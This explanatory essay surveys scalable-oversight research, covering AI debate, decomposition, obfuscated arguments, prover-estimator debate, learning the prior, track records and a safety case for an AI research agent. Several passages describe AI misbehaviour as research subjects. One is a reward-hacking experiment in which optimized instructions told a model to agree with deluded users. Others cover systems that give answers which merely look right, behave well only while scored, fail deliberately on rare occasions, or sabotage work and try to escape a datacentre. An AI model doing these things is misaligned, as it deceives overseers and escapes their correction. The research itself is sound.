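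Harth himself points out that much of this doesn't apply to debate. In decomposition, a person who doesn't yet understand the problem has to work out how to split it, which he suspects is most of the work. In debate, an AI system that already knows the answer provides the split, and the judge only has to follow it. Following an argument may take a limited set of skills, much as a few simple rules are enough to check any proof in formal logic. Harth gave debate about an 80% chance of not failing for a fundamental reason. He said the figure was inflated because practical problems might stop debate before a fundamental one appeared, and he named obfuscated arguments as a serious practical problem.

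His account of primitives still poses a problem for debate when nobody can find an argument after the fact, as may be the case with the chess player's sense that a position is promising. A full justification would have to cover far more continuations of the game than anyone could search, and the player may have no shorter one that a beginner could check.

### Work that doesn't split

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth made a broader argument against decomposition in what he called an uncharitable rant, warning that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He compared the method to an infinite bureaucracy in which everybody has a few minutes and passes the rest of the problem down. He thought anyone who had worked in a company with more than a dozen people would know that people are bad at splitting up intellectual problems.

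Wentworth's most useful example is a contract. A business owner knows roughly what they want but doesn't know the law, so they rely on a lawyer, who doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expects the two of them to produce a worse contract than a single owner who was also an expert in contract law. He has seen the same problem with product designers who can't write code and the engineers who work for them. People have had strong financial reasons for centuries to solve this problem, and he thinks they still have no good general solution.

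An engineer who joined the discussion said that splitting up a design can fail because somebody has to understand all the parts to see the best fix. On one project, the best way to fix a problem with a laser might be to change the algorithm, and the best way to fix a problem with a chip might be to realise that the customer's requirements were not quite what everybody had thought. Ten people could manage by constantly explaining things to each other, but the project would have collapsed with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

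Wentworth accepts that some work splits well, including assembly lines and markets in interchangeable products. He is much more optimistic about mathematics than about "anything touching the real world". When someone pointed out that large companies achieve more than individuals, he replied that this was the wrong comparison. A hundred people can obviously do more than one, he said, but decomposition requires them to do so without any one of them ever taking on a large part of the problem.

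He also cites an experiment by Ought, a research organisation that tested decomposition on people. Participants worked on a hard mathematics and programming problem in short turns, and each left notes in a shared document for the next person. A participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating each other's work, and that eventually somebody would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in one turn. *Solving math problems by relay*, a discussion of the experiment, is more cautious. It reports that the groups found the problems hard, but that it was unclear whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame, so little could be concluded about the larger question. The result also doesn't separate the two sides very well, because Shah, who is more hopeful about decomposition, had predicted before the experiment that short turns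 might end with one person ignoring the notes and working out the answer alone.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replied that evidence from human organisations may not carry over to copies of an AI system. Copies of one system could share a single aim, whereas employees have different interests even when most of them are trying to help. In the economic theories he had studied, most of the waste in firms and markets comes from differing interests. Employees are also expensive, so organisations limit how many they use to coordinate the work, while a developer could add more copies cheaply.

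Wentworth answered that people who share an aim can still lack the information they need. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about what they could do, until they agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. They trusted one another to report honestly. The price saved them so much time because each of them could use it to judge how much a risk mattered to the others.

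Wentworth also thinks very large groups create a problem even when every copy means well. A copy near the bottom of the tree might decide that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something, and send that up instead of the answer. If the message is catchy enough, other copies will pass it on whether or not it is correct, so in a large enough tree, the messages that reach the top may be the ones that spread best.

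Wei Dai was not convinced that these problems would be as serious with almost unlimited free labour. He said he was also sceptical of decomposition, and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence. Shah added that developers could work out a detailed way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted that point but thought somebody should test it on people first. Wentworth's examples are therefore good evidence about groups of people but much weaker evidence about copies of an AI system.

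They also concern doing the work, while a judge in a debate only has to check it. The contract shows how the difficulty can carry over to checking. The owner and the lawyer can go through a finished contract clause by clause. But suppose it lacks a clause protecting something that the owner cares about and has never thought to mention. The lawyer doesn't know that the owner cares about it, and the owner doesn't know that a contract could protect it. They can find nothing wrong with any clause and still sign a bad contract.

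## The view that robust arguments can be checked and fragile ones cannot

Barnes and Christiano made an exception for long arguments whose conclusions hold even if several steps are wrong, since random checks would probably expose a false conclusion. Researchers who built on this exception in 2025 and 2026 held that a judge can check a robust decomposition, in which the conclusion changes only if many subclaims are wrong, even when it has a great many subclaims. In their view, a fragile decomposition, in which one or two wrong subclaims would change the conclusion, must be short for a judge to check it. The number of important decisions a judge can check would then depend on how many have a robust argument.

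### Prover-estimator debate

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he has to point to the wrong subclaim and can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives him an easier task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then says whether his estimates are too high or too low and picks a subclaim for the next round. She gains points only when she gets the direction of his error right, and she gains more when the error is larger.

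In the earlier example of the loose cover plate, Bob knew that one of Alice's two claims had to be false, but not which one. Now he can express that uncertainty by giving each claim a 50% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know whether the plate is loose either, so she can't tell which of his figures is too low, and the obfuscation doesn't help her.

The drawback is that the protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary. A dishonest Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the one. Alice knows that every step is correct, but whichever step she picks, she can show only that Bob's estimate was off by one percentage point. If her argument had contained one hidden mistake, Bob's estimates would have been reasonable. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both.

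The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, where small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. (Their first version defined stability differently and contained an error, which three of the authors later found and corrected.) Alice needs only one stable argument for her conclusion. Buhl and colleagues note that instability leads the protocol to give no answer rather than a false one, but that the protocol won't be very useful if this happens for a large share of the questions that matter.

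Barnes made a similar point in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. Her concern was how a protocol could accept the honest arguments, since she had never doubted that one could reject every suspicious argument. A proof in which every step has to be correct still fails under the protocol.

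The guarantee also has practical limits. It holds on average over many questions, so Bob may still lose on a particular one. The bound on how much computing Bob needs grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so it is useful only for small splits. The proof also uses the true answers to build Bob's strategy, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not that training would find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play both roles in debates about long reading passages. The models settled on uninformative moves or exploited weaknesses in the estimator. Guan and Hou attribute these failures to the training method rather than model size, but they started from a model with about a billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about stronger debaters.

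### Catching a lie without knowing where it is

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in 2026 works for the same kinds of argument and is simpler:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must lead to her original answer under a rule that everyone accepted at the start, or she loses at once.
3. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in the subclaims. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit allows, he shows this and Alice loses.
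4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with a higher chance of picking those that matter more to the conclusion. Alice splits that subclaim in the same way.
5. After an agreed number of levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

If Alice's main answer is wrong but follows from her subclaims under the rule, enough of those subclaims must be wrong to change the conclusion. Bob needs only a reasonable chance of picking one of the false subclaims, without having to know which they are.

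The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ (rho). A guessing game illustrates it. Alice secretly chooses which of her subclaims are false, and she must choose enough to make her conclusion false. Bob then picks one subclaim. If both play as well as possible, he finds a false one with probability 1/ρ. A low ρ means that a lie has to be spread over much of the argument, which makes it easy to find.

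Li and colleagues prove that a lie at the top reaches the person at the bottom of d levels with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. An honest Alice whose splits all stay within the limit always wins, whatever Bob does. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every individual question. But Alice must know the right answers to the subclaims she puts forward, so an expert who knows only the overall answer couldn't play her part.

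### Ninety-nine studies

Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the 99 published studies on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If there is no such majority, at most 49 of the studies are sound and support the claim, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. If he checks eleven, his chance rises to 95%.

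Now suppose that Alice says 50 of the 99 studies support the claim. A single misreport could decide the matter, so Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50. For a 95% chance of finding that one misreport, he would have to look at 48 of the 50 studies. The number of studies is the same in both cases, but the margin is different:

| Studies that Alice says support the claim | Fewest misreports if there is no majority | Chance that one pick finds a misreport | ρ |
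|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The difference grows quickly when subclaims have subclaims of their own. With three levels and a ρ of about 4 at each, Bob catches a lie about once in 4³ = 64 debates. With a ρ of 50, he catches it about once in 50³ = 125,000. Reading the whole tree would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If all 99 studies had to support the claim, ρ would be 99, and Bob's method would be no better than reading everything.

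Alice can't avoid this by splitting a long chain into short pieces. If she cuts a chain of 1,000 steps in half, both halves have to hold, so ρ is only 2. But reaching a single step takes ten splits, and the factors of 2 multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Irving and colleagues could get through the chain in ten rounds because they assumed the opponent knew which half contained the mistake.

Even 64 debates may be too few if the person judging the leaves makes mistakes, because in the theorem that person's answers are correct by definition. If they get 5% of leaves wrong, an honest Alice loses 5% of her debates, while a lying Alice who is exposed once in 64 loses about 6.4%. It would take roughly 3,000 debates to tell them apart reliably. If five people judged each leaf and the majority decided, the honest Alice would lose about 0.1% of her debates and the lying Alice about 1.7%, a difference that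 is much easier to detect.

This works only if the five people make different mistakes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats errors that people share as a separate weak point of debate. When a reader asked about biased judges, he gave the example that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If all five people shared that optimism, asking them would be hardly better than asking one.

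### Why more evidence can mean less checking

One of the four conditions for a compact justification was that someone who knows the conclusion is false can find the faulty step. A robust argument can be checked without such a person, because its conclusion is false only if many steps are faulty, and a random check is then likely to find one. Evidence spread over many independent items can therefore be easier to check than a chain in which every link must hold. The 66 studies have a ρ of about 4, compared with 12 for a chain of twelve links.

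Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a judge can check some arguments without an opponent to challenge them. One AI system presents a computation that relies on many human judgments, and the judge tests a small sample of them. This works when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgments changed. The researchers think it natural to expect this stability of anything that rests on human judgment, since people make mistakes and an answer that depends on every one of their judgments isn't very meaningful. To make an argument more robust, they suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people.

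That is a good reason to distrust fragile arguments, but it doesn't show that true conclusions usually have robust arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have them. Barnes thinks there are clear exceptions, such as an AI system that has learned to translate between two languages without seeing translated texts, but she allows that they may be rare. She also thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. For example, a debater might support the same answer about a melting iceberg with both a calculation of forces and an ice cube in a glass.

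Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggested a way to measure how often robust arguments exist. Two debaters argue before a judge about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a certain other theorem. Only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater can describe a different, equally valid proof, so the honest one has to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

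### Three decisions

A real decision works like the 99 studies only if the judge can assess the items one by one and all sides accept the rule for combining them.

A literature review comes close. A judge can often check whether a single paper reports what Alice says it does. Reviewers rarely weight all studies equally, but unequal weights aren't a problem in themselves. Suppose a review has 66 small studies and one large trial that counts as much as 33 of them. Alice claims that the trial and 33 of the small studies support her, which again makes 66 votes out of 99. Bob should pick the trial about a third of the time, and ρ is about 2.9, even lower than before.

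But suppose Bob thinks the trial should count the same as any other study. Alice's support is then 34 out of 67, a single misreport could overturn it, and ρ is 34. Whether the argument is robust now depends on how much weight the trial should get, and nobody can settle that by checking whether Alice described a study correctly.

Studies can also share a flaw that doesn't show up in any of them alone, like the unstated assumption behind the ten safety papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagined. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a stable argument exists if every question for the judge has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, but they warn that asking the judge more questions can't establish that the evidence is independent. If five pieces of evidence each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority of them will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. If all five depend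 on one assumption with a 5% chance of being wrong, a majority will be wrong 5% of the time, and adding more evidence that depends on the same assumption won't lower that rate.

Weaker correlations between errors also matter. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note that its author says no specialist had checked, gives a standard calculation of their effect. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.01, the average of any number of items is no more reliable than the average of 100 independent ones.

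Alice could include "these studies don't share a serious flaw" as a separate subclaim. The conclusion would then require both that subclaim and a majority of the studies. This raises ρ only from about 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob would test the new subclaim about one time in five. This small change fixes the problem if somebody thinks of the possible flaw and the judge can assess it. Brown-Cohen and Irving aren't sure that a judge can tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent.

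Safety-critical engineering often has the opposite problem. The items may be easy to judge, and everyone may agree on the rule, but the rule requires every part to work. If a rocket needs 200 parts to work, ρ is 200, and Bob can win by pointing this out even when the rocket is fine. The load calculation for the bridge was also a chain, but the official could check it because it had only a handful of figures. Contracts can be just as fragile. In their earlier work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas.

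When a system is fragile, people can check every part or change the system so that a robust argument for it exists. Suppose a train has three brakes, any one of which can stop it, and Alice says that all three work. Her conclusion that the train can stop is false only if all three are faulty. In that case, any brake Bob picks will expose her, so ρ is 1. (If the brakes share a supply of fluid, that supply has to be a separate subclaim.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example. When a programmer puts a whole task into one giant function, a reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without being able to find any. If the programmer also supplies many reliable tests, the case for the code no longer depends on any single test. A supervisor who can't check the argument for a design may therefore be able to ask for a different design.

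Hiring at first looks like a small version of the literature review. Suppose a company sets nine work tests and hires anyone who passes at least five. Alice says a candidate passed seven. If the candidate passed fewer than five, Alice has misreported at least three results, so ρ is about 2.3. If the candidate must also hold a valid licence, ρ rises to about 3.3, and Bob should check the licence about 30% of the time. A judge can easily verify a decision like this.

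The main difficulty is judging whether those nine tests and that rule identify the right person. A candidate's independence may be a strength under a manager who delegates and a weakness under one who doesn't, so the judge can't mark it as good or bad without considering the rest of the decision. Two managers may agree on every test result and still disagree about whether one brilliant piece of work makes up for three poor ones. The company can adopt a scorecard anyway, to save time or to treat candidates equally. The judge can then confirm that a candidate meets the scorecard, but there may still be no argument the judge can check that the company should hire this person.

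### Why no other protocol does better

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on fragile arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask.

The proof applies to any method that asks m questions about a tree with d levels, where every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. The tree must contain a set of leaves that the method is unlikely to check, even though reversing their answers would reverse the conclusion. The method's chance of detecting the reversal is at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 95% of the time whether or not the answers are reversed, it needs at least 58 questions for a three-level tree with a ρ of 4, and at least 112,500 with a ρ of 50. These limits hold even if an honest Bob can see the whole tree.

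The bound counts the questions that Bob asks himself as well as those that go to a person. An AI system that can predict human judgments could answer most of them, so a person may have to answer far fewer questions than the bound. In doubly-efficient debate, a person has to judge only a single step, but a fragile argument still takes a lot of work because the debaters have to write it out in full, including all 970,299 leaves in the example with three levels.

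The proof also assumes that every leaf is a different question. In real arguments, the same question often comes up more than once. If fifty studies all use one dataset, for example, a single answer about the dataset settles part of each study.

A protocol could also do better by using connections between human judgments. If an engineer says that a five-millimetre crack in a girder is harmless, nobody needs to ask about a four-millimetre crack in the same place. Chen and colleagues study an extreme case where all the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a formula for which relatively few values determine all the others, just as two points determine a straight line. Their checker needs only one answer, even when the argument is fragile. As far as anyone knows, human judgments don't follow such a formula. Li and colleagues doubt that the strongest known methods of this kind could be adapted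 to people, because that would require something like reading the code behind a person's judgment.

Barnes hopes that a protocol can use what the debaters know to separate fragile arguments that deserve trust from those that don't. Both arguments in the RSA-2048 example are fragile, but if each contained a flaw, the debaters could find only the one in the proof about the primality test. If a protocol could detect this difference, judges could accept the proof, reject the claim about factors, and rely on some other long, fragile arguments as well.

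## The view that the source of a judgment can be trusted in place of an argument

When the inspector can't explain his alarm, the official at the bridge could rely on his record, much as people rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they can't check. With AI systems, the trusted source could be a person, a system or a body of background knowledge.

### Writing down what the data taught

An AI system's judgments come largely from patterns in its training data. If people could read those patterns, they could decide whether to trust them. In 2020 Christiano proposed a method for this, which he called learning the prior. Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation*, using an example about dogs.

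Suppose people have a set of photos, D, labelled by breed. They want to label a second set, D′, but don't know the breeds. Every husky in D is on snow, while some huskies in D′ are on grass. A neural network trained on D may learn that a photo with a lot of white in its bottom half shows a husky. That rule works on D but fails on D′. People would find it much less plausible than the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

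The method makes use of this preference. It searches for the written instructions, z, that give the highest value of

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every photo x in D and its label y. The prior of z is the probability that people give to the instructions before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person would give to label y after looking at photo x and assuming that z is true. Good instructions therefore have to be plausible, and they have to lead the people who use them to the right labels in D. The procedure has four steps:

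1. People judge how plausible different versions of z are, and how likely different labels are if z is true. The developer trains models to predict both kinds of judgment.
2. The developer searches for the z with the highest score on D, and collects new judgments as the search reaches new kinds of instructions.
3. People use the best z to label a random sample of D′.
4. The developer trains a model to predict those labels and uses it on the rest of D′.

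Suppose people find the description of a wolf-like dog a thousand times more plausible than the rule about white pixels. If both lead to the labels in D equally well, the description is preferred because of this prior. But enough data can outweigh the prior. If people using the pixel rule gave each correct label a probability of 95%, and people using the description gave it only 90%, the pixel rule would overtake the description after 128 photos.

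In this method, people generalize from photos with snow to photos with grass, and the final model only has to imitate them on photos from the same pool as its training photos. The method also differs from asking a system to explain its predictions, because people have to be able to make good predictions using z, while a system's explanation may have nothing to do with how it reached its predictions.

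In the bridge example, D might be the records of 3,000 old inspections, including what the inspector heard and what engineers found when they opened the structure. z would be the handbook on bridge noises that the inspector never wrote. The official could read the page about late clatters and estimate the chance of a cracked weld. She would trust the handbook because engineers found it plausible and because people who used it on the old cases got them right.

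Writing such a handbook may be very hard. Barnes points out that people probably learn dog breeds much more easily from examples than from descriptions, and that it is much less clear how instructions could help anyone predict how a protein folds. Christiano also worried that someone who reads a few pages of notes may do worse than someone who has practised on the data for years. A developer who wanted the best predictions would then have a reason to use an ordinary neural network instead.

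### When the instructions are too long to judge

Christiano suggested that z could be as large as a library, so that the labels would be better than those of a person with a few pages of notes. Nobody would have to read all of z to label one photo, because two AI systems could debate what the label should be if everything in z were true, and cite only the passages that mattered.

Judging the library as a whole is harder, because its prior is the probability that everything in it is true. Suppose it contains 5,000 claims and each has a 99.9% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.7%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99.9%. Estimating the prior therefore requires knowing how the claims depend on each other, although nobody can read them all. The obvious solution is to have AI systems debate how plausible the library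 is, but the method then depends on debate working for a very large and difficult question.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) describes how Irving, Shah and Evan Hubinger tried to find a way around this. Irving observed that people often judge something as complicated as a book using arguments that involve only a few of its statements at a time. Perhaps a judge could work out the probability of the whole library from the probabilities of small groups of claims. *Notes* shows with a four-sided die that this can't be true in general. Here are two sets of claims about one roll:

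| Claims about the roll | Chance that any given pair is true | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 25% | 25% |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 25% | 0% |

A judge who knew the probability of every claim and every pair of claims could not tell the two sets apart, and a dishonest debater could exploit this. The same problem arises with larger groups of claims.

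Irving also gave a reason to doubt that each claim depends on only a few others, though it would help if this were true. A model that generates text can change a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of small edits. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, and there is no clear point where the related sentences end. Irving and Shah thought researchers could still make progress by finding out when reasoning from small groups of claims fails. Researchers might then be able to block arguments that exploit those failures, or allow a margin for error.

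Barnes also considered making z a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A blind person could use it to recognise a husky by reading that the detectors for pointy ears and a fluffy coat are active. With written instructions alone, they would have to work through the image pixel by pixel. But the notes might be wrong. If someone labelled the snow detector "husky", z would fit D just as well. To catch the error, people would have to notice that this detector responds without any sign of ears, a tail or a coat.

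About a year after his original proposal, Christiano came to think that z would need to be structured like an ordinary trained network. Irving later suggested that z would probably end up being the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In that case the method, like interpretability research, depends on being able to work out what a network has learned by studying its insides. *Notes* quotes Barnes as saying that she and Christiano had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, although the direction seemed right.

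The later paper *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) does something similar, on a smaller scale, to the part of Christiano's method that learns what people find plausible. It fits a prior over hypotheses in ordinary language to people's judgments, without asking anyone to write the hypotheses down.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a project from summer 2025, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues stored what a system learns in readable text. One language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to raise the second model's score, without changing that model's weights. The team used three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring, one of which rewarded the model for supporting the delusions of users who trusted AI uncritically. The resulting instructions described how to recognise such users and told the model to agree with them.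 When the team removed those lines, the model stopped supporting the delusions.

In two of the three tasks, no set of readable instructions scored as well as ordinary training, and Biddulph and colleagues think some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words. A judge may also find every line of z plausible and still not know what z will do. For example, telling the model to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make it support delusions, even though nothing in the instruction was about agreeing with anyone.

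### Track records

A track record is the scored history of a source's earlier judgments, used as a reason to trust its next one. It requires much less than learning the prior because nobody has to write down what the source knows. A bridge inspector's record is scored by whether the welds were actually cracked, which an obfuscated argument can't change even if it fools a judge. A record also works for both kinds of knowledge that Barnes and Christiano distinguished, since the inspector's judgments can be scored whether they come from step-by-step reasoning or from experience with thousands of bridges.

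Developers can also try to improve the source of a judgment. Bowkis and colleagues mention selecting and training judges carefully, and using structured group judgment such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing each other's. They expect these measures to be insufficient because human judgment is itself limited.

Another approach is to ask each expert only about their own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses this for tasks that are hard to decompose and that no single expert can check from start to finish. It trains systems on labels that identify wrong answers. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. The developer can train on that label without an argument for the diagnosis, but the method still relies on the specialist being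 right about hearts.

Even a long track record helps only if the next judgment resembles the ones already scored. In learning the prior, the developer arranges for this by having people label a random sample of the cases that matter. A one-off decision often has no set of similar cases to sample from. A government deciding whether to leave a currency union, for example, can't draw a random sample of similar departures. An adviser may have a good record on interest rates and elections, but somebody has to argue that the same skill carries over to this decision. That argument may be as hard to check as the argument the record was supposed to replace.

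If a policy takes twenty years to show its effects, the track record covers only judgments made at least twenty years ago. An AI system may have gone through many versions since then, in which case the record describes an earlier version. Decisions can also prevent people from learning whether they were right. If the town demolishes every bridge that the inspector condemns, and nobody examines the remains, people can't tell his false alarms from his correct warnings.

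A good record can also come from a source that doesn't deserve trust. Suppose a developer scores a system on 500 questions that people can check. A system that tries to give the true answer and one that tries to give whatever looks right to the checker could get identical scores. Their answers would differ on the questions that people can't check, which are the ones the developer needs help with. *Notes* recounts Christiano's argument that giving answers that look right may even be simpler to learn, since it depends only on what people can verify. Training might therefore be more likely to produce a system that does this.

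A system might also behave well only while somebody is scoring it. If it has learned to pursue some other goal, it may predict well just to get through training, and it could stop once it expects no further correction. Adding more questions of the same kind to the record wouldn't reveal this.

Random sampling makes it harder for the system to know when somebody is checking, but the system could still deliberately fail on rare occasions. Suppose people check 1,000 answers and the developer then uses the system for 10,000 more. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophic answer is about 10% during the check and about 63% during use. Christiano accepted that learning the prior has the same weakness, because it controls the average quality of the answers and needs a separate defence against rare failures.

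### How many decisions need an argument

Wentworth thinks a supervisor can't accept decisions that nobody can justify just because average quality is good. Wentworth's reason is that using decomposition as the main way of making AI systems safe means splitting every part of the problem, then every part of those parts. A single part that nobody can split could ruin the whole effort.

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues is designed so that individual mistakes matter much less. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI company that uses a system slightly more capable than people to do AI research. Each question it works on would take a person about 5 to 15 days. One copy of the system advises the developers but can't run code. Another works as an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours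 at a time. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

The argument for the agent has four main claims. Debate training has taught the system to play the game well. Playing well means giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. Continued training during use keeps that fraction small. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

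The last claim depends on low stakes. Buhl and colleagues use Christiano's definition, which multiplies the most harm one decision can do by the time until the next retraining. Stakes are low when the result is small compared with everything at risk. Retraining can then correct bad behavior before it does much damage.

Buhl and colleagues suggest stating the overall claim as a limit on the total loss, with two parts. One part grows with the square root of the number of decisions and reflects the delay before retraining. The other grows in proportion to the number of decisions, because debate training leaves some errors that continued training doesn't remove. The developer must be able to tolerate these errors.

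Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run, an average of five (0.5%) are bad, and the errors are independent. If it needs 20 bad actions to sabotage a paper, the chance of at least 20 in one run is about one in three million. If it needs only five, the chance is more than half. The result depends heavily on how many bad actions sabotage requires, and Buhl and colleagues would support that figure by working out in advance how the agent might attempt sabotage.

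Errors may not be independent, because a system with harmful goals could save its bad actions for moments when the judge wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every error does as much damage as possible. They reset the datacentre so that separate runs can't easily build on each other's errors, and they have a checking model debate the finished paper several times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. Repeating the debate helps only if the judges don't all make the same mistake.

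Whether Wentworth is right therefore depends on how errors combine. His claim applies when success needs every part to work, as with the rocket and its 200 parts. The sketch avoids the problem by choosing work where a few errors are tolerable, so it doesn't show that he is wrong about other work. Even in the sketch, developers may use a paper's conclusion to build the next system. If that conclusion rests on a single question that can't be split into smaller ones, his objection applies there too.

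The sketch also depends on most decisions having a checkable argument, because its second claim assumes that a complete debate, with every branch explored and judged, would give the right answer to most of the questions. Buhl and colleagues worry that such a debate could also support some false answers, for example if a debater used a term in different senses in different subclaims. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this.

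Training also leaves a gap, because the system might avoid trying certain winning moves so that training never reinforces them. The developer would need robust evidence that this hasn't happened, and nobody yet knows how to get it. The UK AI Security Institute strongly expects that getting it will require new techniques for looking inside the model.

Even if all of these gaps were closed, the sketch would not cover the following decisions:

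| Decision | Why the sketch doesn't cover it |
|---|---|
| Any decision where one or a few mistakes could cause great harm | Retraining comes too late, and a small average error rate is not enough. |
| Questions that involve value judgments | Buhl and colleagues exclude them from the system's work. |
| Which research to pursue, when developers rely on the advising copy | That copy needs a separate argument, which has to deal with persuasion, misleading advice and over-reliance. |
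| Whether to run code that comes out of the datacentre | The sketch lists malicious code as a threat but argues only against false papers. |
| Actions that could help the agent escape the datacentre | The sketch lists escape as a threat but leaves the argument for later. |
| Whether to rely on a paper that is true but subtly misleading | A debate about whether the paper contains false claims might not catch this. |
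| Questions whose answers can be known only from experience of many examples | Debate may have no step-by-step argument for the true answer. |

The bridge belongs in the first row because people may die if the official wrongly keeps it open, and retraining her adviser afterwards won't help them. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous future systems will probably also face high stakes. Among other things, they hope to reduce the expected harm by generating many possible actions and applying the same kind of training to them before the system takes any. They think this might stop the error rate from drifting, but it would not fully solve the problem that one remaining error could be a disaster.

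## Evidence spread thinly over a large body of material

A reader can finish a film review certain that the critic liked the film, yet be unable to find a sentence that praises it. Historians and detectives often reach conclusions the same way, from many details that each prove very little. The four views first differ here, on whether someone who checks the material in pieces can confirm a judgment formed from the whole.

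Small weights are hard to check one at a time. Suppose a review contains 40 independent details, each 1.1 times as likely to appear in a favourable review as in an unfavourable one. A judge who starts out undecided should be about 52% confident that the review is favourable after reading one detail, and about 98% confident after reading all 40. A judge who sees only one detail therefore has to notice a difference of about two percentage points. If judges treat every detail as worthless, they stay undecided. If they overrate each one slightly, at 1.2 instead of 1.1, the combined odds rise from about 45 to 1 to about 1,500 to 1. Checking a random sample works well when each item is either right or wrong, as with the 99 studies, but here the judge has to get each item's weight almost exactly right.

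Details can also change one another's meaning. For example, a compliment in a review may be ironic, and only someone who has read the rest of the review will notice. In that case, no one can give each detail a fixed weight and then combine the weights.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

In an experiment published in 2020, Ought tested whether people could check such judgments in pieces, using reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert read the whole text and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim had to be at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, even if it was false. In the full trees, quotations from the review supported a few subclaims, which supported the main claim. A second expert added quotations that might undermine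 each step.

Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the quotations or subclaims beneath it. When quotations directly supported the claim, the judge saw only a few hundred characters of a review that could be as long as 5,000.

At least four people judged every step. Ought took a percentile of their estimates, such as the 25th, and passed the step if that figure was above a threshold. It accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

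The team collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right.

| What the judges saw | Judgments | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 826 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
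| The main claim with quotations | 344 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of a full tree | 1,552 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With the full trees, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. The judges could not have done this from general knowledge, because people who saw only the main claim gave true and false claims the same median probability, 50%. Checking in pieces can therefore expose some bad arguments, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims.

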